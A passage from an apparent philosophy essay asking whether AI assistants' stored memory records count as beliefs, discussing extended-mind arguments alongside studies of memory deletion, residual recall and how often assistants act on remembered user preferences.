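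Clark and Chalmers also deny that it matters that Otto reads what Inga simply remembers. This point is awkward to apply to a language model, which has no separate channel for remembering. A stored record and a message the user has just typed both arrive as text in the context window. One could conclude that, for a language model, reading its own store is remembering, or equally that a record it hasn't yet read is no more a belief than the user's next message is. Clark and Chalmers ask in passing whether a person believes the contents of a page before reading it. Presumably the person does not, so anyone who thinks a record is different needs to point to something other than the way it arrives, such as the system's regular reliance on it.

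Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives some theoretical support to the modest description. Rupert distinguishes the hypothesis of embedded cognition, that thinking depends very heavily on props in the environment, from the hypothesis of extended cognition, which Clark and Chalmers defend, that some of those props are parts of the thinking. Rupert points out that a thing can depend on something that isn't part of it. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If the two hypotheses explain a case equally well, Rupert would choose the embedded one because it is more conservative and keeps the ordinary boundary of the organism.

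This argument is quite persuasive about Otto, since psychologists have learned a great deal by treating the human organism as a unit. But an assistant has no organism to supply a boundary. The network is the obvious substitute but a poor one, because the same weights serve many users, and a question about Friday's dinner gets different answers depending on whose records come with it. Only the notes explain the difference between two users' assistants, as with Otto and Twin Otto. Engineers may have good reasons to keep the network and the database separate, but those reasons don't settle where an assistant's mind would end if it had one.

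Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as stored memory but draws the opposite conclusion from Clark and Chalmers. Gertler holds that the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences, so Inga's stored address is no more a mental state than Otto's is. This view would let us deny that the assistant believed anything in April, but it would also mean that the human friend who wasn't thinking about anyone's diet then had no such belief, in the strictly mental sense. Clark and Chalmers call this kind of view extreme, though they allow that it may be the most consistent way to deny Otto's belief.

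### Doubts about the reader

Nobody doubts that Otto has beliefs, so the dispute about him concerns only the notebook. With a language agent, there is also a dispute about whether the system that reads the notes has beliefs. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that the behaviour and architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the kind of beliefs and desires that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need.

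In *A Critical Examination of AI Wellbeing Claims in Language Agents*, the AI consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, the behavioural doubt is about Fodor's third condition. According to his records, John Lin, a character in the simulated town, has a wife. But his stilted conversation and thin married life do not fit the many small things people expect of someone who believes he is married. A simpler explanation might be that he is a fictional character and the model is producing text about him.

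Current models write far better dialogue than GPT-3.5, which the characters ran on, but this doesn't distinguish belief from fiction, because a better novelist also writes better dialogue. A coding agent's record that the tests need a local database is a more useful example. The database is real, the tests pass or fail, and the agent can act sensibly on the record without resembling a human character such as a husband, so the appeal to fiction has much less to explain.

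The architectural doubt relies on a thought experiment by Ned Block. His machine, known as Blockhead, holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a gigantic table and giving the reply listed there. Most people agree that it would have no beliefs. According to OwnYourAI, Bradley observes that Park and colleagues treat the language model as a black box, so it could be replaced with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The character would still invite people to the party, and the memory stream would contain the same sentences, which would still affect what the character did. If this version has no beliefs, then sentences plus behaviour are not enough for belief, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to explain what happens inside the model.

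A real language model is not such a table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that models memorise some of their training text but also produce new text, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible inputs 100 tokens long, and there are perhaps 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no table could have a row for every combination of a record and a question. A model that uses "The user is vegetarian" sensibly when somebody asks about a layover in Osaka must be working out what the record implies for the question.

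This doesn't fully answer Bradley, because a system that isn't a lookup table might still be just as mindless. Researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, so the activations contained information about a board the model had never seen. Millière and Buckner caution that probing by itself shows only that the information is present. To test whether a model relies on it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the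 output changes. Work of this kind suggests that Blockhead is a poor comparison for language models, though representing a board of 64 squares is still much simpler than having a belief about a person.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also raise the problem of fictional characters. Suppose that a novelist gives some characters a full set of beliefs and desires, then carefully reasons out what each would do at every step. These characters seem to have inner states with the right roles, which would suggest that they have beliefs. To exclude them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to marionettes. A marionette's behavior could be as complex as that of a person or more so, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They suggest that something in this position has no mental states of its own. The novelist's characters are in this position, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini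 think Microsoft is too, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers with that action in mind. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, language agents would not be excluded in this way, because no designer had beliefs about the particular things they go on to do.

Bradley objects that the requirement either is false or threatens to exclude language agents too. If the world were a simulation, or a god had planned every human action, somebody else's thoughts would explain people's behaviour, but people would surely still have beliefs. Language agents may fail the requirement because the designers of the simulated town wrote each character's first beliefs and goals, much as a novelist does.

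The first half of this is a serious problem for the requirement as a general condition on having a mind. The second half is weaker. Writing someone's starting beliefs is different from deciding each of their actions, and parents do something like the first with their children. A version in which the language model is the novelist seems to be a bigger problem for language agents. If the model works out what John Lin would do by representing him and his likely conduct, then each of his actions can be explained by someone else's thoughts about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would probably answer that the model isn't someone else, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. They may be right, but then we can't use the requirement to settle anything until we know what counts as part of the agent.

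### Borrowed meaning

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) applies to every notebook, whoever reads it. Written words get their meaning from how people use them. If English speakers had used "vegetarian" for people who sail, the assistant's record would be about sailing. Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts don't get their meaning this way, since people could think about food without first agreeing on a convention. They consider meaning that doesn't depend on convention, which philosophers call non-derived content, necessary for a state to be cognitive. The writing in Otto's notebook has meaning only by convention, so they conclude that it can't be a belief.

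Clark replies that conventional symbols can appear in thinking too. A student who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is plainly thinking, even though the circles get their meaning from a textbook. Adams and Aizawa themselves allow that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve meaning that isn't borrowed from convention. So perhaps a belief can have a conventional part, as long as the system that uses it also has states with meaning of their own, which Otto's brain can supply.

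Goldstein and Levinstein spend most of their paper on whether a language model can supply them. They go through several theories of how a physical state comes to represent something. On some of these theories, the state must carry information about the world, and on others it must have arisen through selection, as eyes did through evolution. They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions, with training serving as the selection process. But their claim is about activations, which exist only while the model is processing a text. Someone who agrees with both pairs of philosophers should say that in June, while the assistant is reading the record, it has a meaningful state about the user's diet, and that it had none in April.

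The objection is more damaging to the case for assistants' beliefs than it first appears, because it supports the view that assistants only read their notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini counted the fact that a language agent thinks in English in favour of its having beliefs, but for Adams and Aizawa the same fact counts against the stored sentence being a belief. The objection is weakest in its premise that a belief's meaning cannot be borrowed from convention. If a state's role can make it a belief, as functionalists think, then a sentence with the right role would qualify even if its meaning began as a convention. Adams and Aizawa need a separate reason to require unborrowed meaning, since the observation that human thoughts have it does not show that all beliefs must.

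### How much like human memory must a store be?

Rupert also argues that notebooks lack the detailed profile of human memory. People tend to remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Old learning can also interfere with new learning, so that someone who has learned to pair "John" with "Sally" is slower to learn a list that pairs "John" with "Mary". Otto's notebook shows neither effect. For example, he can write down the second pair as easily as the first. Rupert infers that notebook entries and human memories are different kinds of thing, and that a science of memory gains nothing by treating them as the same kind.

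The usual reply is that these effects are features of human memory, and that belief is a broader category. If visitors from another planet could learn any number of name pairs without confusion, nobody would conclude that they had no beliefs about who was married to whom. This seems right, but the less detail we include in the role of a belief, the more things can play it, eventually even the contact list on a phone. Conditions like those Clark and Chalmers took from Otto's case have to exclude such things, and Rupert's objection shows how much the argument depends on these conditions.

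Rupert's argument does not apply to AI memory stores quite as it does to notebooks, because some stores imitate features of human memory. In the scheme that Park and colleagues published, unused records fade and can be displaced by others. The resemblance is superficial, though, since a programmer could remove it by changing one formula. It would be strange if that change stopped the records from being beliefs, or if adding the formula had made them beliefs.

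Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, questions whether Inga's memory is anything like a notebook. Clark and Chalmers write as though her belief were stored somewhere until she retrieved it. Loader suggests instead that remembering may be a kind of action. If some people do remember in a way that resembles looking things up, they may have learned to do so from using notebooks and similar objects.

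If Loader is right, human beliefs are not sentences in a store, so the representational version of the argument cannot rely on an analogy with them. The dispositional version would be largely unaffected, because it needs only that Inga would walk to 53rd Street if she wanted to see the exhibition. Loader's criticism is also about people. An assistant does have a memory store, and the open question is whether having one amounts to believing. Loader's picture might even suit systems that have no record to fetch, such as one that works out a user's diet from old restaurant bookings when somebody asks.

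Another objection is that stored sentences do not adjust to one another as a person's beliefs do. The strength of this objection depends on what happens when a record changes.

### Stable dispositions

Even a model with rich inner representations may not have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief combines representation with dispositions to act, and they are much less confident that models have the dispositions. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find it suggestive that models playing games seem to carry out fairly rich plans, but they conclude that the evidence is not decisive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also find it unclear whether a language model by itself has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

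Everyday attributions of belief also depend on stability. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal agriculture. When we say this friend believes that eating meat is wrong, we mean a lasting trait, not a passing episode. The paper gives this as one reason why it is more plausible to attribute beliefs to a language model than most other mental states, since the attribution can rest on patterns of behaviour.

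A memory store might supply some of the stability that a model lacks. An assistant that learned of a user's diet in March would have no information about it in June unless the diet had been recorded. A stored record lets the assistant allow for the diet in both months, as long as the record reaches the model and the model uses it. Unlike a model's goals in general, this disposition is narrow, and anyone can check it by asking about restaurants, recipes and airport meals in separate sessions and seeing whether the answers fit the record.

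Stalnaker's definition of belief refers to desires, however, and the store does not obviously supply them. According to the course slides from Sorbonne Université, Patrick Butlin accepts that the characters in the simulated town are agents and represent their goals, but doubts that these goals are desires, because the designers fixed them and the characters never revise them when reflecting on their memories. If Butlin is right and belief requires desire in his demanding sense, the characters have no beliefs, however many sentences they store. A dispositionalist could reply that belief requires much less. An assistant that reliably tries to give the user a helpful answer has an aim, and "The user is vegetarian" changes which answers would be helpful. It is hard to say whether such a minimal aim is enough for belief, because philosophers developed these definitions for people and animals,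 whose desires are not in doubt.

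## Editing and deleting: whether records can be changed one at a time

Propositional modularity holds, in part, that beliefs come and go separately and that a particular belief can cause a particular piece of behaviour. Both claims can be tested on an assistant, because someone can delete a single line from its memory store and see what changes. When Henry forgets only where the car keys are, nobody can look inside his head to confirm that he has lost just that one belief.

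Ramsey and colleagues illustrate separate loss with a "semantic network", an older psychological model of memory in which every proposition is its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. They draw the network twice, the second time with one proposition missing and everything else in place. Claude's present memory comes close to this, since a user can change or delete one topic file without touching the others. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's old name in one file, and every later conversation uses the right name. Deleting a whole file may remove more than the user intended, since a file can hold several facts, but editing one line avoids that.

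A continuously rewritten summary is harder to change one fact at a time. Suppose ChatGPT's summary of a user includes the sentence "Cooks meatless meals with a partner and wants recipes that travel well for hiking weekends." That sentence could easily draw on three or four chats. If the user objects to "meatless", the system has to write a new sentence, which may leave out the partner or the hiking. Summaries also change when nobody has corrected them, whereas saved memories, according to OpenAI, stay until someone deletes them. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one customer who had used the saved items as a "lightweight configuration layer" found the new design disruptive. That customer was probably storing instructions more than facts, but anyone who needs a sentence to stay exactly as written has the same problem.

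This counts against the summary less than it seems to, because beliefs don't have an exact wording. If the assistant stops treating the user as vegetarian but still takes the partner and the hiking into account, it has lost one belief and kept the others, even if every word of the summary is new. A list therefore passes the test of separate loss almost automatically, and a summary passes whenever the rewrite removes the one belief and preserves the rest.

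### What each control removes

ChatGPT has several controls for getting rid of a fact, and they do quite different things. OpenAI's help page describes these effects:

| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that item to personalise replies | Mentions of the fact in past chats, and possibly a log of the item for up to 30 days |
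| Deletes the chat | The transcript goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Corrects the summary | The remembered information | The chats, files and emails it came from |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The original source |
| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT can no longer read the app | Past chats that already used the app's content |

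To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, the user has to find it in the summary, the saved memories, the chats (including archived ones), the file library and the connected apps. Switching memory off does not delete the chats, and ChatGPT may store new information from them if the user switches memory back on.

"Don't mention this again" differs from the other options because it targets what ChatGPT says. A friend who is asked never to bring up a divorce will keep quiet about it, but still believes it happened and will avoid seating the ex-spouses together. Likewise, an assistant that no longer mentions a user's diet might still use it to choose restaurants. In that case, the user has changed what the assistant says without changing the candidate belief.

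Claude's two memory designs handle deleted chats differently. Anthropic explains that in the current list, entries made from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too. The older design rewrote a single synthesis every day, so material from a deleted chat dropped out within 24 hours. That design was worse for editing one fact at a time but better at keeping the memory tied to its sources. The list is closer to human memory in this respect, because people often remember a fact for years after forgetting the conversation in which they learned it.

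### How a deleted fact comes back

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in March, "I'm vegetarian, please remember that", and ChatGPT saves the line. In May the user asks for a birthday menu in a new chat, and the reply begins, "Since you don't eat meat, here are three mushroom dishes." By June the user has started eating meat and deletes the saved memory. In July the user asks where to have dinner, and the system searches past chats, finds the March message, and recommends a vegetarian restaurant. The user then deletes the March chat as well. In August ChatGPT suggests mushroom dishes again because it finds the May chat, where the user never mentioned a diet but ChatGPT itself said the user doesn't eat meat.

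*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who asks Microsoft's Copilot to forget something sensitive. The fact disappeared from Copilot's "Saved memories", and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later reply referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history. In another example, a user tells a model about living in Paris. Even after that message and the model's acknowledgement are deleted, anyone could work out the city from later replies.

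Even with a short context window, later replies can carry information from a message the model no longer sees. Ohrimenko gave a model only the last five messages of a conversation. The user gave the location in the first message, which the model could no longer see when it wrote the eighth. The eighth message still contained information about the location, because the model had seen the first message when it wrote the fourth, and the fourth when it wrote the eighth. Under the strict rule Ohrimenko therefore proposes, deleting a message also deletes every reply written with that message in the context window, every reply written with one of those replies in the window, and so on. If the system includes a message in the context window every time, deleting it deletes everything that came afterwards. Ohrimenko's system avoids this by showing the model only the most relevant past messages and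 recording which ones it used.

Memory software multiplies copies in the same way. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) ran a standard set of long conversations through such software, and the model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue while it could see older memories. One widely used package, mem0, also saved the old text of a deleted memory in a history table. That table matters less to the question of belief than the derived memories do, because no model reads it, whereas a derived memory can turn up in the next reply.

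### What remains after deletion

Measuring how much a deleted record still influences an assistant requires a comparison with an assistant that never had the record. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using pairs of copies of a system. One copy received a made-up secret code, stored the message, and compiled a summary that repeated the code. The experimenters then deleted the message but not the summary. The other copy went through the same steps with a neutral message. When the experimenters asked for the code, copies running a small open model that had received the secret answered correctly in 68 percent of cases, and in 64 percent when the secrets were of a kind not used in developing the test. The copies that had never received the secret got none right in either set of 200.

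The summary contained the code word for word, so it is not surprising that the model could read it out. In a second experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of each code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, so that the full code appeared nowhere. Three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 percent of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the experimenters also removed or rebuilt everything the system had derived from the deleted record. They could do this because their system kept a complete list of what was derived from what.

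*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that can be inferred from other things the user has said. Zhang and colleagues wrote fifteen fictional conversations, each covering one to three months, with 456 secrets in total. One secret is that the user's company has hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Different messages reveal who was hired, who owns the firm, and who is married to whom. Zhang and colleagues deleted every statement of the secret and everything derived from it. They then asked the system a multiple-choice question, once letting it search its own memory and once giving the model all the surviving evidence.

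In a store that kept each message verbatim, the system's own search led to the right answer over 90 percent of the time before deletion and 57 to 60 percent of the time after. In all five kinds of store, models given the surviving evidence directly still worked out 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. That figure fell to between 39 and 76 percent after a model chose ten more messages to delete. In the verbatim store, the system's own search then led to the right answer about one time in ten, although the surviving evidence still supported it more than four times in ten. Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant's failure to answer doesn't show that it has forgotten.

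These two studies have different implications for separate loss. If a summary repeats a deleted record, the system still has the belief and has lost only one copy of it. A belief can then correspond to several records, and deleting one is like tearing a page out of Otto's notebook when he has written the address on two pages. But if the system can only infer the deleted fact from other records, it has lost the stored belief. If Henry forgot that the keys were in the refrigerator and worked it out again from the groceries he had been carrying, we would say he had forgotten and then figured it out. At most he had a tacit belief in between, and a secret that takes four linked messages to derive hardly follows easily enough to count as one.

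For the same reason, an assistant that has lost a belief may still differ from one that never had it. People often forget their evidence but keep the conclusions they drew from it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested a model whose memory stores each exchange as numerical entries instead of text. The model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers when an exchange's entries were removed than when it was told to forget the exchange, but a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. The remaining trace is a privacy problem, but it is little evidence against the view that records are beliefs, since a similar trace would survive in a person.

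Commercial assistants are harder to examine because outsiders can't see everything they store. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five of them in June and July 2026, before Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory. They created accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes each, discussed those attributes during ordinary tasks, and later asked questions such as "Do you remember my blood type?" When they had deleted only the chats, ChatGPT gave the right answer 35 percent of the time, and Claude and Gemini about 10 percent. They then deleted everything the controls allowed and waited 48 hours. Claude's rate fell to 0.6 percent and Gemini's to zero, but ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7 percent of the time.

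Jarin and colleagues used unusual values to rule out lucky guesses. This works well for a rare illness but less well for relationship status or alcohol use, which have few possible answers and were among the attributes that ChatGPT still disclosed. Copilot disclosed 23.8 percent after full deletion when the attributes had come up naturally, but only 1.9 percent when they had come from pasted text containing words like "remember". With only two invented people, the exact percentages may not mean much, though ChatGPT's was high both times. The study also found that specific questions brought out, on average, about 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages showed. This makes it harder to delete records one at a time, because a user can't delete a line without knowing that it exists.

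### Removing one record to see what it did

Everyday psychology assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau inferred the lie from the closed hotel or the cancelled train. For an assistant, the obvious way to look for such a fact is to ask the same question with and without one record, keeping everything else the same, and compare the replies. *ConMem* (2026) uses this design to judge whether a memory helps or harms.

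Comparing one reply generated with a record to one generated without it proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random and can reply differently to identical input. Suppose an assistant recommends a restaurant with a good meatless menu in 19 of 20 replies when it has the record "The user is vegetarian", and in 6 of 20 when it doesn't. The record raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.95. Yet someone who generated just one reply of each kind would see a meatless recommendation in both more than a quarter of the time (0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285), and might conclude that the record did nothing. They could also credit the record for a change of restaurant that happened by chance. *ConMem* therefore has one judge compare the quality of the two replies blind, while another checks whether the reply used the memory.

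Generating more replies does not help when either of two records is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the store also contains "The user prefers restaurants without meat", and that either record alone raises the rate to 0.95. Removing either one leaves the rate unchanged, so each appears to have no effect when tested separately, although removing both would lower the rate to 0.30. *MeClear* (2026), which looks for harmful memories, addresses this by measuring how much a record adds to different combinations of the others. In the example, the diet record adds 0.65 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.325. The other record has the same average.

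That average divides credit fairly, but it doesn't answer the question about Clouseau. Alice's wish to talk to her research assistant might be what sent her to the office even if she would otherwise have gone to send e-mail. So on Ramsey and colleagues' view, a belief can cause an action that would have happened without it. The removal test shows whether a record made a difference, but in cases like Alice's it doesn't show whether the record was the cause.

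Retrieval logs partly resolve this. If the record about restaurants never reached a model while the assistant was preparing its reply, it played no part, and the reply can be attributed to the diet record. If both records were in the context window, the network processed them together, even though they are stored separately, and it may be no clearer which one it relied on than it was with the facts about fur and paws in Network A. This somewhat weakens the case for separate causation, but most records have no duplicate, and for those the removal test gives a clear answer.

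Logs are a poor guide to how much a retrieved record contributes. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if a system always retrieves the same number of memories, the scores its replies receive cannot determine the credit due to each memory. Suppose a system retrieves three records every time, and each adds a fixed amount to a baseline score. Raising every record's contribution by 1 and lowering the baseline by 3 would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so no one could tell from the logs, however many there were, which set of values was right. Measuring the contributions requires varying what the system retrieves, as the removal test does.

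*MemCalib* (2026) traces the influence of memory to individual sentences in a reply. It scores each small piece of text for the influence of chosen memory items, adds up the scores in each sentence, and compares them with a human annotator's labels. In one of its two examples, the high-scoring sentences were those that showed the memory's influence, and in the other they were those that still went against what the memory required. Methods like this could show that a record about diet affected the choice of restaurant but not the directions to it.

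Users of ChatGPT have much weaker tools for finding out what one record does. In May 2026 OpenAI added a list of "memory sources", which shows some of the context behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The list can leave factors out, so a record missing from it may still have influenced the answer. A user can also ask the question in an unpersonalised temporary chat, but this removes all the memories at once. Deleting a single saved item doesn't isolate its effect if the same fact remains in an old conversation. The programmer Simon Willison had to restart an experiment in 2025 when he realised that ChatGPT could tell from previous chats that he was in Half Moon Bay. A system whose whole store is open to inspection is better suited to testing a single record.

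### Changing a record without giving a reason

The ease of editing may seem to count against calling the records beliefs. People normally change their beliefs because they have learned something. To convince a friend that you now eat fish, you have to tell them or order salmon in front of them. A Claude user can replace "vegetarian" with "eats fish" in a file without giving the system any evidence, and Claude's replies will take the new line into account from then on.

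But people lose beliefs without any reason too. Henry took a nap and lost his belief that the keys were in the refrigerator, though he had no grounds for giving it up. A head injury can erase what someone knew about the past year, and the surgeon whom Clark and Chalmers imagine tampering with Inga's brain could presumably make her believe that the museum is on 51st Street instead of 53rd. We would call the result a false belief with a strange history. So a state that can be changed by brute force may still be a belief.

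Being told something is different from having a record edited, because it gives the hearer a reason to believe it. When someone tells Henry where the keys are, he can consider whether the speaker would know, and he can refuse to believe it. An assistant can also learn this way. If the user types "I've started eating fish", the model reads this as the user's statement, in the context of the conversation, and may ask whether shellfish is included before the record changes. Editing the file bypasses this process. The user usually has a good reason for the edit, and knows better than anyone what they eat, but the system doesn't receive that reason. It receives only the new sentence, which looks as though it had always been in the file.

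In most assistants, a model writes and updates the records in response to what users say. If direct editing were the only way to change a record, that would be a serious objection to calling it a belief. A thermostat's setting is so unlike a belief about the temperature partly because it changes only when somebody turns the dial. The effect of other information after an edit is more telling. If Inga woke from the surgery believing that a vegetarian friend loved steak, she would sooner or later notice the friend eating lentils and begin to doubt it. An edited record behaves like a belief to the extent that the assistant's other information can count against it in a similar way.

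## Retrieval and use: whether records guide behaviour when they matter

If Inga could recite the museum's address but went to the wrong street whenever she wanted to see an exhibition, we would doubt that she believed what she recited. A record in an assistant's store could similarly have no effect on what the assistant does. Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions rule this out for Otto, because he consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, finds the entry easily, and takes it to be true.

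### Consulting the store

Some assistants meet the first condition more fully than Otto does. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories to the model's input at the start of each conversation. An assistant built this way has the diet record in its input even when it is helping with a tax form.

An agent that keeps its notes in a folder has to open the folder before it can use them, so developers tell it to. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, publishes a prompt with the instruction "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". The need for this instruction does not by itself show that the notes aren't beliefs, because Otto's reliance on his notebook would be just as real if a doctor had first ordered him to use it. But the agent relies on its notes only as long as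 the developer keeps that line in the prompt.

Advice for coding agents has moved away from loading everything. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends a short CLAUDE.md, with most of the detail in other files that the agent opens when needed. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude follows long files less reliably. A system can therefore load its whole store in every session and still make little use of a given line.

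### Knowing and acting

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests whether systems act on what they can recall, and introduces the experiment with an example. A user asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy, and the memory software records the allergy. When the user asks for a Thai dish in a later session, the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

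They tested 1,000 "preferences", a term that here includes allergies and emotional troubles, spread over 50 invented people. For each preference they prepared three versions of the conversation in which it came up, and they tested each version separately:

- **Explicit:** the user says outright that pollen brings on hay fever every spring.
- **Incidental:** the user wants help with an email, which mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park.
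- **Inferential:** the user never mentions an allergy but talks about sneezing on windy days among the blossoms, and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

Feng and colleagues fed each system the conversations piece by piece, along with many unrelated ones, and then gave it two tests in separate sessions. The know test was a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The act test was a task where the preference ought to matter but wasn't mentioned, such as choosing a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A reply passed the act test if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it took more account of the preference than a reply from the tested model without memory. Models that had seen none of the conversations passed under 3 percent of the know tests, so guessing hardly helped.

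The sixteen systems used five kinds of memory design. Some models simply received the whole history in the context window. The other designs all used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and supplied it with passages found by keyword, passages found by embedding, facts from a structured store, or records that the system itself managed. The main measure was

utilisation rate = (preferences that passed both tests) ÷ (preferences that passed the know test)

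These are the results for eight of the systems, in percent, with the utilisation rate averaged over the three strengths:

| Design | System | Know: explicit | Know: incidental | Know: inferential | Utilisation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history | GPT-4o-mini | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| Whole history | GPT-4o | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 32.1 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 57.0 |
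| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 | about two-thirds |
| Keyword search | BM25 | 86.7 | 16.8 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
| Embedding search | text-embedding-3-large | 97.6 | 20.0 | 39.7 | 31.8 |
| Structured store | mem0 | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Self-managed | Self-RAG | 94.2 | 25.0 | 53.8 | 35.3 |

When the user had stated a preference outright, nearly every system could report it, but even the best one acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall. Incidental preferences were the hardest to recall, harder than those the system had to infer. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because a passing detail never becomes the focus of the conversation. The March remark about lentils was an incidental preference, so the assistant in our example did well to save it.

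The comparison between the first row and the mem0 row most favours the view that records are beliefs. Both systems use GPT-4o-mini, but the first reads the entire history and the second reads short facts that mem0 has extracted from it. The extracted facts more than tripled the utilisation rate. Information evidently guides this model's behaviour much better when it is in a separate sentence than when it is somewhere in a long transcript.

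But the act test is a noisy measure. Given the whole history, GPT-4o-mini passed 14.4 percent of the act tests for incidental preferences but only 9.1 percent of the know tests. So in at least 5 percent of cases it passed the act test for a preference it couldn't report. Some of these passes may be luck, and in others the model may have used a detail that a direct question didn't bring out.

The gap was widest for health and medical preferences, which systems acted on least often. They acted next least often on emotional preferences, even though they recalled those best. Feng and colleagues think the links are harder to make for these preferences, because connecting stress at work with advice on productivity takes more thought than connecting a favourite cuisine with a restaurant.

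To find the cause of the failures, they reran the act test on the 722 cases in which mem0 had passed the know test but failed the act test. First they gave the model the original piece of conversation. If it now passed, they attributed the failure to retrieval. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". A pass then meant that the model had failed to extract the preference from the conversation, and another failure meant that it had not applied a fact it had been told. Retrieval accounted for 30.7 percent of the cases, extraction for 53.0 percent and application for 16.2 percent.

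For explicit preferences, retrieval was to blame in almost half the cases. The search can miss a sound record if the question doesn't resemble it closely enough. A question about allergies resembles the record about hay fever, so the search finds it, but a question about picnics resembles it much less. The application failures are stronger evidence against the claim that the system believes what it has stored, because the model had the record in its context and still planned the picnic without using it. But these failures were a minority, and the model acted on the preference in about five out of six cases once it had the right text.

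Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real use, where histories are messier and each fact has more competitors. But better models would narrow it. Among the systems that read the whole history, the utilisation rate rose from 16 percent for the weakest model to about two-thirds for the strongest. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Belief relative to a task

People have gaps of this kind too. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes Jack, who seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't come up with the name. If Jack believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither.

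Elga and Rayo conclude that we must say both what information someone has and for which purposes they can access it. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. The two contain the same listings, but only the second is useful to someone who has a number and wants a name. They propose to describe a mind with an access table, which lists situations and the information available to the person in each. Sometimes people can act on information that they can't state. For example, cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but most will say the opposite if asked to explain how they turn.

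One could object that Jack has no belief about his neighbour until a question brings it to mind. The suggestion that an assistant only reads its notes is similar. Elga and Rayo ask what fact about Jack, before he is questioned, explains his quick answer to one of the questions. If the explanation is that he has a memory and not yet a belief, we still have to specify which questions would call up the memory, so the account is again relative to purposes. Likewise, anyone who holds that the assistant merely reads its notes must specify which requests lead it to read which notes in order to predict what it will do.

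Here is an access table for the record "The user is vegetarian", with an extra column for the outcome. The assistant is invented, but each row follows a pattern researchers have found.

| Task | Information available about diet | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether the user eats meat | The user is vegetarian | Answers correctly |
| Recommend somewhere to eat on Friday | The user is vegetarian | Picks a place with a good meatless menu |
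| Plan a weekend in Lyon | None, because the search returns only records about travel | Books a lunch of sausages and tripe |
| Write the menu for a butcher's wedding in the user's short story | The user is vegetarian | Serves the guests lentil loaf |

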